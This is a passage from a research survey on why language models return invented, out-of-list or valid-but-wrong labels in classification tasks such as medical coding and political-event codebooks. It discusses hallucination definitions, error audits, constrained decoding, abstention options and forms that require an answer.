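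The study didn't test newer models or models that could look up codes. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning after finding that it lowered accuracy in preliminary tests. The study's rates therefore apply only to the three models tested, answering mostly from memory, and a coding product built on the same models could do much better.

### Tests outside medicine

Models make similar errors with job codes. Achananuparp and Lim (2025), in *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification*, tested whether seven models could supply the eight-digit code for each of the 1,016 occupations in a US government classification, such as 15-2051.00 for data scientists. In October 2024, GPT-4o supplied 91% of the codes correctly from memory, Gemini 1.5 Pro 55% and Llama 3 8B 8%. When the prompt gave five codes to choose from, these scores rose to 94%, 89% and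 58%.

GPT-4o's score shows that a model can memorize an arbitrary code list of this size almost completely. SNOMED CT is hundreds of times longer, which may be one reason the newer models did so much worse on it. Achananuparp and Lim counted only exact matches, so their results don't show how many of the wrong codes were invented. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Career Mobility Analysis* (2025) used the same classification and had to repair invalid codes, some from older versions of the list and others that had never existed.

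Labels made of ordinary words are easier to produce, but models still invent some. *Multi-Label Topic Assignment via LLM Distillation* (2026) trained three small models to assign topics from a fixed set. The largest, with eight billion parameters, returned an out-of-list label in 100 of 39,172 cases, or 0.26%. It invented 29 different labels, compared with 17 for the four-billion-parameter model and 22 for the smallest. Most were plausible, such as "shipping-issue" and "return-issue". Training on the label set probably explains much of the low rate, so it isn't directly comparable with the SNOMED CT results.

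Library subject headings are a harder case because their list isn't completely fixed. The Library of Congress publishes hundreds of thousands of headings, but its rules also let cataloguers add subdivisions for places, periods and types of work, so a valid heading may not appear in the published list. Chan (2026), in *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, observes that models tend to produce headings that look right but break these rules.

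Two papers give different results for the same early test, in which Chow, Kao and Li (2024) asked ChatGPT to suggest subject headings for 30 theses and dissertations. *Better Recommendations* (Tang and Jiang, 2025) reports that about half of the headings were both valid and specific enough. *A Hybrid Framework for Subject Analysis* (Liu, Thomale and colleagues, 2025) cites the test as finding only 23.3% valid. The two papers seem to use different standards, which may explain the disagreement. A validity rate for subject headings is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as valid.

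Liu and colleagues also tried replacing each out-of-list heading with the most similar of about 318,500 real ones. With this change, Llama 3.1 8B found 52% of the cataloguers' headings, up from 43%. But only 9% of its suggestions matched a cataloguer's choice, up from 8%. This share was low partly because the model suggested about 15 headings per book, far more than cataloguers normally assign.

Automatic replacement can also hide the fact that a model suggested a term outside the list. *An Extreme Multi-label Text Classification (XMTC) Library Dataset* (2026) describes a system that matches a model's suggestions to the subject terms used by German libraries. For one document, the model suggested "Spoofing", a real concept that wasn't on the list. The system replaced it with "Täuschung (Militär)", meaning military deception, which is on the list but was wrong for that document. Checking whether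 a term is on the list would have caught "Spoofing" but would accept the replacement.

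## Ignored instructions and factual errors: how to tell them apart

The model broke a rule about which terms to use when it chose "Spoofing", which wasn't on the list. The library system then replaced it with a listed term that followed the rule but didn't fit the document, making the classification false. Researchers disagree about whether both errors are hallucinations, and many papers don't define the word. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes that the share of papers with an explicit definition has fallen steadily since 2021, and that most papers report a single rate for all errors.

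### The dispute over definitions

Huang and colleagues count a broken instruction as a failure of faithfulness, since the instruction is part of the input that the output should match. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, express this view mathematically. Each prompt $q$ has a set $F(q)$ of acceptable responses, and a model hallucinates whenever

$$\text{LLM}(q) \notin F(q)$$

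"Paris" is a true answer to "What is the capital of France?", but it is outside the set if the prompt asked for a translation of the question. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the definition, taken literally, also excludes a response with the right meaning in the wrong form. A model that returned "business, because the article concerns interest rates" would then have hallucinated, even though it chose the right topic.

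In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) divide hallucinations into 11 types, including doing a different task from the one requested and missing a requirement such as format, length, subject or tone. They trained models to detect all 11 types, so these models should flag an answer that is too long even if every statement in it is true.

In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) adds "instruction hallucination" to factual and faithfulness hallucination as a third type, reasoning that exact compliance with instructions matters more as people use models in structured applications. But the paper's overall score combines only factual accuracy, coherence and fabrication rate, so a formatting error wouldn't directly affect it.

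Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, as inconsistency with the prompt or the training data. They call agreement with the world factuality and treat it separately, partly because judging it requires an outside authority, which may be hard to find or controversial. They also point out that the two problems need different remedies. A model that abstains when unsure will hallucinate less but won't gain any facts, whereas retrieval can supply the missing ones.

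In their own tests on 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 405B was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted and GPT-4o on 45%. But Llama declined to answer 57% of the questions, so it got only 32% of the whole set right, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. Llama is therefore the better model only if avoiding made-up answers matters more than getting many correct ones.

The narrower definition is hard to apply because few developers publish their training data. Bang and colleagues assumed that the models had trained on Wikipedia, and they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, which in practice is close to an ordinary test of factual accuracy.

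Their definition also counts some true answers as hallucinations. In one example, the prompt includes a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, then asks where they took place according to the document. "Paris" is true, but it counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

It is less clear whether a broken format requirement counts as inconsistency with the prompt. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as an inaccurate internal model, visible in the output, of a reference "world" such as a document or database. It treats errors in planning or in the reward used for training as a different problem. By this definition, a model that misrepresents what a label list contains has hallucinated, while one that represents the list accurately but ignores it has not. The distinction is sensible, but the output alone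 may not reveal which happened.

Combining the two error types affects reported rates differently depending on the model and the task. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) used human labels for 17 models' answers to 827 Arabic questions, most of them chosen or written to provoke errors. GPT-5 had a factual hallucination rate of 25.15% and a faithfulness hallucination rate of 0.73%, so combining them would change its total by less than a percentage point. For Noon, a small Arabic model, the rates were 85.01% and 13.30%. A faithfulness hallucination here usually meant misreading the question. The prompt's only other requirements were a short, realistic answer in Arabic, so models had few format rules to break.

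Alansari and Luqman also separate hallucinations from errors. If a model gives a wrong answer but expresses uncertainty, they count it as an error but not a hallucination. A model could therefore lower its hallucination rate by hedging, without getting more answers right.

### Three questions about a label

For classification, three questions are more useful than a general taxonomy:

- Is the output on the list that the prompt allowed?
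- Does the thing it names exist at all?
- Is the label true of the item?

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) gives an example from a news report about schoolboys in Pakistan who were demonstrating for the release of a detained student. They met Rangers, a paramilitary force, at a barricade, which led to scuffles and firing. The prompt included the codebook from BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan with 12 event types. A codebook defines each label and explains when to use it.

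The codebook defines a violent political demonstration as a crowd that gathers in response to a political event and becomes violent, whether the crowd or the police start the violence. A riot normally involves no state forces. Mistral-7B, a small open model, returned the correct label. The other three outputs in this table are illustrations:

| Output | On the list? | Exists? | True of the report? | Diagnosis |
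|---|---|---|---|---|
| `VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Correct label |
| `RIOT` | Yes | Yes | No | Valid but wrong label |
| `PROTEST` | No | Yes, in a dataset on US protests | Yes, in the everyday sense | Out-of-list label from another scheme |
| `STUDENT_DETENTION_PROTEST` | No | No | The words fit, but no rule defines them | Invented label |

`PROTEST` breaks the instruction to use only the provided labels, but the model didn't invent it. The same is true of the correct LOINC code that GPT-5.2 returned instead of a SNOMED CT code. The invented label breaks the same instruction and is also a fabrication, even though it describes the event quite accurately. Calling it a factual error would suggest that the model misunderstood the report, which it may not have.

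As with medical codes, a program can check whether an output is on the list, but judging whether a label is true of a report usually takes a person who knows the rules. It is harder here than with medical codes to establish whether a label exists at all, because nobody can search every codebook ever written.

The test also has to start from the model's raw output. In one case, Mistral-7B returned `COUNTER_PROTEST`, but the researchers' matching program recorded it as `PROTEST`. An unrequested explanation should count separately as an instruction-following failure, since it doesn't affect any of the three answers.

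### An error analysis by hand

Halterman and Keith examined samples of Mistral-7B's outputs from three datasets. In addition to BFRS, they used the Crowd Counting Consortium's data on US protests (CCC) and party manifestos labelled by policy topic. They first studied about 50 errors on the manifestos to develop six categories, then sorted each output into one of them:

| | BFRS | CCC | Manifestos |
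|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the codebook | 12 | 8 | 142 |
| Outputs examined | 24 | 50 | 62 |
| Model correct | 38% | 48% | 11% |
| Reference label wrong | 4% | 10% | 8% |
| Text faulty or missing context | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Non-compliance | 0% | 2% | 45% |
| Mistake in meaning or reasoning | 50% | 26% | 29% |
| Other, such as an ambiguous rule | 4% | 10% | 2% |

The last two columns add up to only 98%. The samples are small, so finding no non-compliance in 24 outputs is weak evidence. If the true rate were 10%, a sample of that size would still contain none about 8% of the time. The samples also seem to over-represent rare labels, since the 24 BFRS outputs cover all 12 event types. The percentages may therefore not hold for the full datasets.

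Non-compliance includes answers with more than one label, as well as invented labels. One manifesto promised more financial support for poor university students. The model answered `WELFARE_POSITIVE`, then added in brackets that the label might be `EDUCATION_POSITIVE`, which was the reference label. Both labels were real, but the codebook explicitly excluded education from the welfare label, so the model also made a mistake about the rules.

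Another manifesto promised immediate permanent residency for new spouses entering Canada. The reference label was `MINORITY_GROUPS`, but the model invented `IMMEDIATE_PERMANENT_RESIDENCY_FOR_NEW-SPOUSES_POSITIVE`. Its output described this label as the best match and placed it under "External Relations", as if it were in the codebook. The fabrication came with its own supporting explanation, much like the manual for `dotenv-vault-lite`.

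Halterman and Keith don't report how many of the roughly 28 non-compliant manifesto outputs contained an invented label and how many contained several labels. The 45% is therefore an upper limit on the share of outputs they put in this category for inventing a label.

How the researchers treated explanations affects the rate even more. The prompt asked for the label "with no other text", but Mistral-7B almost always added an explanation, and the researchers chose not to count this as non-compliance. If they had, the rate would have been close to 100% on all three datasets. Under the strict definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, nearly every output in the table, including the correct ones, would be a hallucination.

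Mistakes in meaning or reasoning are different because the label can be valid but wrong for the text, so checking it against the list of allowed labels would not catch the error. In one BFRS report, Taliban fighters attacked an army post. The model chose `ATTACK_ON_STATE`, which the codebook reserves for attacks by another country's armed forces, even though its explanation correctly described the attackers as non-state fighters. In a CCC example, the model chose `RALLY` for an article whose first sentence contained that word, although the codebook's definition of a demonstration fitted better.

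An automatic check can also miss non-compliance. Halterman and Keith tested whether a permitted label appeared anywhere in the output, so the double answer about welfare and education would have passed. They ran that test only on BFRS. The better models almost always passed, which is partly why they didn't restrict what the models could generate.

These results come from a small model released in 2023, so they are weak evidence of how often current models make each mistake. The categories are still useful because one accuracy score for the manifestos would have hidden that nearly half the outputs failed before anyone could judge whether a single chosen label was correct.

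### When the rules or reference labels are wrong

Some disagreements with the reference labels aren't the model's fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, provide a procedure for separating them. They look for labels with unusually poor results, find which other labels the model confuses them with, and read five to ten documents for each major pattern of errors. They then assign each case to one of four causes:

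- **Model error:** The written rule clearly supports the reference label.
- **Reference-label problem:** The rule supports the model's answer, or very similar documents have different reference labels.
- **Codebook defect:** The rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, but clearer wording could fix it.
- **Missing substantive rule:** Settling the case would require a new decision about what the category means.

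Only codebook defects lead to new wording, which Tai and Li then test on documents they didn't use for the diagnosis.

They applied this to BFRS with Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger than Mistral-7B. Of the reports labelled `OTHER`, the model put only 42% in that category and called 30% assassinations. The codebook defined `OTHER` mainly by what it excluded. It defined an assassination as an attempt to kill a specific person, but it also included a rule that coders should use the label when a body is found with bullet wounds or signs of torture. A model could follow that rule exactly and still disagree with the reference label.

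Tai and Li rewrote both entries. On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score for `OTHER` rose from 43% to 54%, a gain with a plausible range of 3 to 19 points. The score for `RIOT` also rose, although they hadn't changed its entry. The average across all labels hardly changed.

They did not change the rule for labeling government attacks on civilians, even though the model recognized only 46% of these cases. Some nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had different reference labels. Rewriting the rule to match such labels might have raised the score without improving the classification.

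The other codebook they audited covers politicians' statements about European summits, including whether they claim credit for an outcome, share it or merely describe events. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team probably relied on conventions it never wrote down, so a language model given only the published codebook couldn't be expected to follow them.

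The distinction between a model error and a codebook defect depends partly on the model. Tai and Li wrote one revision of the summit codebook to address errors made by another model, Gemma 4 31B. The revision raised Gemma's F1 on credit-sharing statements by about 4 points but lowered Llama's by about 3. The reviewers also decided the causes of errors from only a few documents. In tests on new data, most of the revisions helped at least one model reproduce the reference labels, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the new rules are better definitions.

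In their earlier hand analysis of BFRS, Halterman and Keith attributed half of the outputs in their sample to mistakes in meaning or reasoning. Some of these outputs may have involved rules that Tai and Li's audit later found defective. But Mistral-7B also made clear mistakes, as in the Taliban example, so defective rules don't explain all of the errors.

### Nonexistent and unwarranted medical codes

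Medical coding has a similar distinction. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) calls a code that isn't in the official codebook a Type I hallucination, and a real code for a condition the patient doesn't have a Type II hallucination. For example, J18.9 is the ICD-10-CM code for unspecified pneumonia. If a doctor's note says that pneumonia was ruled out, assigning J18.9 is a Type II hallucination, or, in this report's terms, a valid but wrong label.

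Type I doesn't separate made-up codes from retired ones or from codes in the older ICD-9 system, as the question about existence would.

Yu's system has a language model suggest codes and a program check them. The program looks up each code in the official list, so nonexistent codes can't get through. It then searches the note for supporting evidence, for negations such as "no evidence of", and for signs that a condition is in the past. It also looks for codes that conflict with each other. The searches of the note use imperfect rules and can't guarantee that the patient has the condition.

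On 5,000 cases, every code the system returned existed, while 9% of GPT-4's codes didn't, even when it always picked the most probable token. But the paper gives the system's precision as 92% in its abstract and 88% in its main text, so 8% or 12% of the system's codes were still wrong. Calling such a system "zero hallucination" is accurate only for Type I.

Even the 8% to 12% may include errors in the answer key as well as unwarranted diagnoses. The hospital records used ICD-9 codes, which Yu converted to ICD-10-CM, and only 24.3% of the older codes have an exact equivalent. Yu also works for a health technology company and was evaluating their own system.

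### When following instructions and being right conflict

Some prompts, such as the *GhostCite* request for a fixed number of references, are difficult or impossible to follow without inventing something. The SNOMED CT prompt created a similar conflict by requiring a code for every phrase. A model that couldn't produce the right code had to break an instruction or return a wrong code. If it invented a code, it gave the required answer but broke the rule that codes must be valid.

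A fixed list of labels can create the same conflict without any invention, because an answer that follows the instructions will be false when no label fits. BFRS avoids this with `OTHER`, though the audit shows that such a category needs clear rules of its own.

Several recent experiments test whether compliance and accuracy generally improve together. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates them by giving small models familiar tasks with an instruction that conflicts with the usual goal. A model that performs the task as usual shows that it can do the task but has not followed the instruction.

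*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reports that in mathematics, three open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters complied less with the user's constraints as their chains of reasoning grew longer. The paper suggests that long reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the final answer, which may weaken the instruction's influence.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) offers another explanation for the same experiments, in which reinforcement learning for reasoning consistently made several Qwen models more accurate but less compliant. If training rewards only the correct answer, the reward does nothing to preserve the habit of following other instructions. The paper proposes adding a separate reward for compliance. Its explanation is plausible, but the trade-off alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

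The trade-off may not be inevitable. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) compared models answering questions from retrieved documents and found that the ones following every instruction weren't necessarily accurate, and vice versa. Reasoning models generally followed instructions better, the opposite of the result in mathematics, but their accuracy was mixed. GPT-5 models did well on both measures.

These experiments show that improving accuracy doesn't automatically improve compliance, which is a good reason to measure the two separately in classification. But none of them counted invented labels, and they don't show that a model must choose between a valid label and a correct one.

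### Matching the remedy to the fault

A correct label in the wrong format is the easiest fault to repair. If the model adds an explanation to the label, a program can remove it, as long as the program doesn't turn one label into another. The matching program made that mistake with `COUNTER_PROTEST`. Retraining the model to stop adding explanations would be unnecessary if nobody needs the raw output.

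If a model returns a real label from another scheme, the prompt should name the required scheme and release. Converting the label is another option, but the ICD-9 example shows that many labels have no exact equivalent.

Checking outputs against the list of valid labels or using constrained decoding will stop invented labels. Either method should preferably let the model abstain when nothing fits. Halterman and Keith tried a weaker method that made words from the prompt more likely. It produced very slight gains on the manifestos and none on the other datasets. This isn't strong evidence against constrained decoding. The words "immediate permanent residency" were in the prompt, so the model could still have built that invented label from them. BFRS and CCC also had almost no invalid labels to prevent.

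When a model chooses valid but wrong labels, it needs to apply the definitions better, and training can help. After Halterman and Keith trained Mistral-7B on human-labelled examples, its F1 rose from 53% to 82% on BFRS and from 15% to 38% on the manifestos. The improvement didn't carry over to codebooks it wasn't trained on, which suggests the model had learned these particular labels rather than how to follow a codebook.

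If a rule is defective, the codebook's authors need to clarify it, and if the answer key is unreliable, someone needs to review the disputed reference labels. Training is the wrong remedy for either problem because the model may learn to agree more closely with wrong labels.

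## Why invention persists in classification: experiments that change one condition

Reading a model's errors can show that it invented a label, but not what led it to do so. To test a possible cause, researchers can remove it and see whether the model still invents labels. They have done this for four conditions: having to recall codes from memory, being free to write anything, choosing from a list on which nothing fits, and filling in a form that doesn't allow an empty answer.

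### Choosing from search results

*Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for recall by giving 33 models a list of search results to choose from. The test used 437 short Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2, a primary care classification with about 1,300 categories. For each expression, the engine retrieved 10 to 200 similar clinical terms with their codes. The model had to return one code, or an empty answer if no result was good enough.

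Invalid codes almost disappeared for most models, and most chose only codes that were in the results. The exceptions were mainly very small models. This fits the SNOMED CT experiment, in which retrieval nearly eliminated nonexistent codes.

Of the 33 models, 28 reached an F1 above 0.8 with at least one list length, and the best, GPT-4.5 preview, scored 0.874. Much of this accuracy came from the search engine, since a program that always took the first search result would have scored 0.804.

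In most of the remaining errors, the model chose a wrong code even though the search had found a relevant one. With 100 results in the prompt, 18.6% of the codes that GPT-4.5 preview returned were wrong. The figure was still 16.5% when the researchers counted only expressions for which the search had found a relevant code. Some of these apparent errors may be faults in the answer key. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for "drug use" covered two possible codes, which led the researchers to conclude that the key was wrong to accept only one.

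Coding a full clinical note is much harder than this task. Each query was a short phrase, so the model didn't have to decide which facts needed a code. Several search results often share a code, too, and the paper's example for *dor coluna* ("back pain") contains only three different codes. Yuan and colleagues found that models coding clinical notes often coded a symptom separately from the condition that explained it, such as difficulty walking (R26.2) in a patient with a displaced disc (M51.27). The models also coded suspected conditions, which outpatient coding rules discourage. All these codes exist, so a list of real candidates wouldn't prevent such errors.

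### Blocking everything outside the list

Search results make the right codes easy to copy, but the model can still write something else. Constrained decoding restricts it to allowed outputs. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Before the software picks each token, a separate program checks whether each candidate, added to the text so far, could still lead to an allowed output. It sets the probability of candidates that can't to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

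Suppose a model is classifying the article about interest rates and each label is a single token:

| Label | On the list? | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| economy | No | 0.5 | 0 |
| business | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| politics | Yes | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Before blocking, the two allowed labels had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls their total, 0.5, the feasible mass. Dividing each probability by this total gives 0.6 and 0.4.

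The model no longer answers "economy", which isn't on the list, and it now gives the right answer, "business", 60% of the time instead of 30%. But it also wrongly answers "politics" 40% of the time instead of 20%. Checking answers against the list would have caught every "economy", but it can't catch "politics", because that label is on the list.

Blocking also hides the model's uncertainty. For another article, the model might give "business" 0.6 and "politics" 0.4 before any blocking. After blocking, the two articles have identical probabilities, although the model had put half its probability for the first one on a label outside the list. *When Model Editing Meets Service Evolution* (2026) found that constrained decoding consistently lowered entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread across the options, in a system that recommends web services. The paper calls this a reduction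 in uncertainty. In the news example, entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.97 bits, but the model has no new information about the article. A developer could preserve the evidence of uncertainty by recording the feasible mass before blocking. A low value wouldn't necessarily mean that the label is wrong, since "economy" is nearly a synonym for "business".

#### Labels longer than one token

The arithmetic is more complicated when a label has more than one token. Suppose the list contains "sport" and "health policy", and each word is one token. The model gives "sport" a probability of 0.3, "health policy" 0.2, and "health news", which isn't on the list, 0.5. Rescaling the probabilities of the two listed labels to sum to 1 would give "sport" 0.6 and "health policy" 0.4.

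Blocking one token at a time gives a different result. The word "health" keeps its full probability of 0.7, because an allowed label begins with it. The program then blocks "news", so "policy" always follows. "Health policy" ends up with 0.7 and "sport" with 0.3, which reverses their order. In general,

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\prod_t \alpha_t}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability the model gives to an allowed label $y$, $q(y)$ is its probability with blocking, and $\alpha_t$ is the feasible mass at step $t$. For "health policy", the feasible mass is 1 at the first step and 2/7 at the second, and 0.2 divided by 2/7 is 0.7. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) explains that the distortion arises because the program checks only whether the text so far is allowed, without considering how likely the model is to finish it in an allowed way.

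No $\alpha_t$ can be greater than 1, so blocking never makes an allowed label less likely. This supports the argument in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that the technique generally improves answers when the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. But if the right answer isn't on the list, blocking can only make wrong labels more likely.

#### Blocking invented packages

*PackMonitor* uses constrained decoding to limit the package names a model can write to the 706,618 on the Python Package Index. It intervenes only when the model writes a `pip install` command in a block of code. From that point, every token must begin or continue a registered name, and the name can end only where a registered name is complete. The system builds and saves a map of the allowed continuations in advance, because building it takes 4.4 seconds, while loading a saved copy takes less than a tenth of a second.

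The researchers ran 1,000 test prompts on each of five small open models from 2023 and 2024. The system reduced the share of package names that didn't exist from between 3.25% and 8.39% to zero, and responses took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long. The paper gives the delay as 0.05 to 0.3 seconds, but its timings for CodeLlama show an increase of almost 0.6 seconds. Scores on a standard coding test stayed the same, as expected, since the system only acts on install commands.

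Like a lookup, the system can't check whether a registered package is safe or right for the task, and it doesn't cover package names in other files. Blocking a name can also force the model to choose a wrong one. One invented name in the paper is `google-protobuf`; the real package is `protobuf`. If the model has already written `google-`, it can't go back and must finish with a registered name that starts that way. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether the resulting programs run.

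Models also return wrong values in the correct format on other structured tasks. On *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

### When no label is right

The ICPC-2 prompt allowed an empty answer, but most models had difficulty giving one when no code fitted. For the query "inguinal", which is too vague to code, Llama 3.2 1B returned the code for groin pain.

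*LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested models on classification tasks with the correct label removed. One of its datasets has 1,000 questions from bank customers, each with one of 77 possible intents. With the full list, GPT-4 chose the correct intent 69.4% of the time. When the researchers replaced the correct intent with "none-of-them", GPT-4 chose that option only 1.83% of the time and Claude 3 only 0.9%.

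The models did much better on questions about children's stories, which had only four options. There, GPT-4 chose "none-of-them" 80% of the time and Claude 3 about 50%, compared with 96% for people. The bank results may exaggerate the problem, because another of the 77 intents may fit almost as well as the deleted one. The models also had trouble distinguishing the intents when the right one was available.

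In another version, the prompt didn't mention that all the options might be wrong. Some of the stronger models then wrote their own option and explained it. This suggests that a gap in the list can cause out-of-list labels. Similarly, in the image classification study, such labels were most common for photographs that matched none of the listed classes. But the researchers who deleted the answers suspected that the models had seen the datasets in training. If so, the models may have been recalling the deleted answer.

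#### Offering "none of these"

Newer models abstain more often, though the differences between them are large. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, deleted the correct answers to some questions about long passages and tested 11 models with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. They compared two ways of letting a model abstain. One prompt's instruction allowed the answer "none", while the other listed "none of these" among the options. The number of options stayed the same. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that six of the models answered anyway:

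| Model | Allowed by the instruction | Listed as an option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.7% | 33.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5% | 45.7% |

Listing abstention as an option helped all 11 models. With the option listed, Qwen3-8B abstained on 54% of the unanswerable questions but only 19% of the answerable ones, so it wasn't choosing the option at random. It could often detect that no answer fitted, but it hardly ever abstained when only the instruction allowed it to.

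The models did worse when five questions shared one pool of options, even though the instruction again allowed "none". In that format, seven of the eight open models answered 87% to 100% of the unanswerable questions. Unnecessary abstentions were more common with the listed option than in the pooled format for ten of the 11 models. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate rose from 14.4% in the pooled format to 27.0% with the listed option. The formats differ in other ways too, so the listed option may not explain the whole increase.

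Constrained decoding didn't cause these wrong answers. The researchers used it to keep the smaller models' answers in the right format, and turning it off for Qwen3-8B changed no score by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Models also abstain much more often when the wrong options are obviously wrong. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026), they chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists filled with random options. They did so for 79% to 88% of lists that used each question's own wrong options from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and for only 7% to 37% of lists from European Court of Human Rights cases. Medical codes are probably closer to the court cases than to the random lists, since neighbouring codes often differ by one detail.

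After "none of the above" was removed, the models' average confidence on the court cases and on a tool-selection dataset was still between 0.74 and 0.87. A developer who accepted every label with a confidence above 0.7 would therefore let through many wrong ones.

### Forms that don't allow an empty answer

Programs often use a model to fill in a form in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data. A schema defines the form's fields and the values each one allows. If the schema requires a value that the source doesn't contain, the model must either break the format or supply one without evidence.

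Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but not the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. Each model answered in prose, in a form where every field could be left empty or marked "insufficient evidence", and in a form that required an answer. The last form asked for a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. These are the rates of invention for six of the models:

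| Model | Prose | Form that allows abstention | Form that requires an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that a form can cause invention. The model didn't have the replies in any of the three conditions, but it made up a reaction almost only when the form required one. Usman concludes more broadly that the form itself causes hallucination. That is less convincing for the nine open models, because each of them invented a reaction at least 65% of the time even when answering in prose.

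Haiku's rate was 0% because it refused to fill in the required form in all 40 trials and wrote an explanation instead. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. These responses were honest, but a program expecting JSON would treat them as failures.

Usman also gave models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. When the form required an answer, GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation, writing "no quote available" instead. A text field leaves room for a disclaimer, but a fixed list doesn't unless its author adds one. The three Claude models invented nothing in this test. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so general caution doesn't explain the refusals.

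Telling the models not to infer sentiment made no difference to GPT-5.5 with the required form, but it reduced Phi-4's rate from 100% to zero. These results come from only ten trials per model.

Allowing abstention doesn't always prevent invention. Usman used constrained decoding on five small open models, with "insufficient evidence" or an empty value available in each field. In about 200 trials, the models never used either option for the sentiment, themes or quotation, but they chose "insufficient evidence" for the level of controversy 12 times. Usman interprets this as the models not abstaining where it would mean giving up an answer. A simpler possibility is that controversy is harder to guess from likes and replies. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

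#### Asking for too many items

Barali and Paudel (2026), in *Padding to k*, isolated the effect of a schema's minimum list length. They tested eight open models on 558 real documents with a known number of items to extract, such as requests in emails or medicines in case reports. When a document had too few items, adding an unenforced minimum to the schema raised the share of overlong lists from 34.5% to 55.4%. The minimum had no such effect on documents with enough items, and setting a maximum instead barely changed the rate. The increase therefore comes from asking for more items than the document contains, not simply from mentioning a number.

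In one email, a manager asks what percentage of a colleague's time would go to a certain type of work. The schema required at least three requests, so Qwen3.5-9B returned that question, a sentence about the accounting group and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan" as requests.

Most of the added entries were real text from the document, and about half passed a check for whether they occur in the source. They are like valid but wrong labels, since "Thanks, Alan" is in the email but isn't a request. A medical coding prompt that requires at least three codes could cause the same problem, though Barali and Paudel didn't test one.

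The tested remedies helped only partly. With an enforced minimum, allowing "N/A" lowered the share of padded lists from 90.1% to 51.0%. Telling the models that fewer items were acceptable on average removed the effect of an unenforced minimum, but the models then missed more real items. Sending a short list back with an error message, as some software does automatically, raised Qwen3.5-9B's padding rate from 10.0% to 69.0%.

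### Invented evidence for valid labels

Developers often ask for a quotation or a reason with each label so that a person can check the label. The model can invent the quotation or reason too, and checking the label against the list of allowed labels won't reveal this. In Usman's test with constrained decoding, the five open models always returned a valid sentiment label and never left the quotation field empty. A typical output labelled the reaction "positive" and quoted a reply that nobody had written.

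Fabricated quotations are less common when the model has a real source to quote. *VetScore* (2026) measured this in long answers to veterinary questions. The excerpts matched the source exactly 93% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 42% of the time for Mistral Small 4, which fabricated more than 14%. Many of Mistral's other mismatches were accurate paraphrases or differences in formatting. Software can catch most fabricated quotations by searching the source for the exact text, but it would also reject these paraphrases and formatting differences.

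A genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim beside it. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the quotations Claude Opus 5 attached to its clinical claims fully supported only 37.1% of them. When another model searched the sections Opus had read, it found enough evidence to raise the figure to 85.1%. In most of these failures, then, Opus had the evidence but didn't quote enough of it.

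If a prompt requires a quotation from the discharge summary for every code, the model could have nothing to quote even when the code is correct, a problem similar to the one with Usman's required form. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) searched a large collection of hospital records for passages supporting the codes assigned to each stay, and found none in the discharge summary for 20.6% of the assignments. The software may have missed some passages, and some evidence may be in other documents. Nobody has tested whether this requirement leads models to invent quotations.

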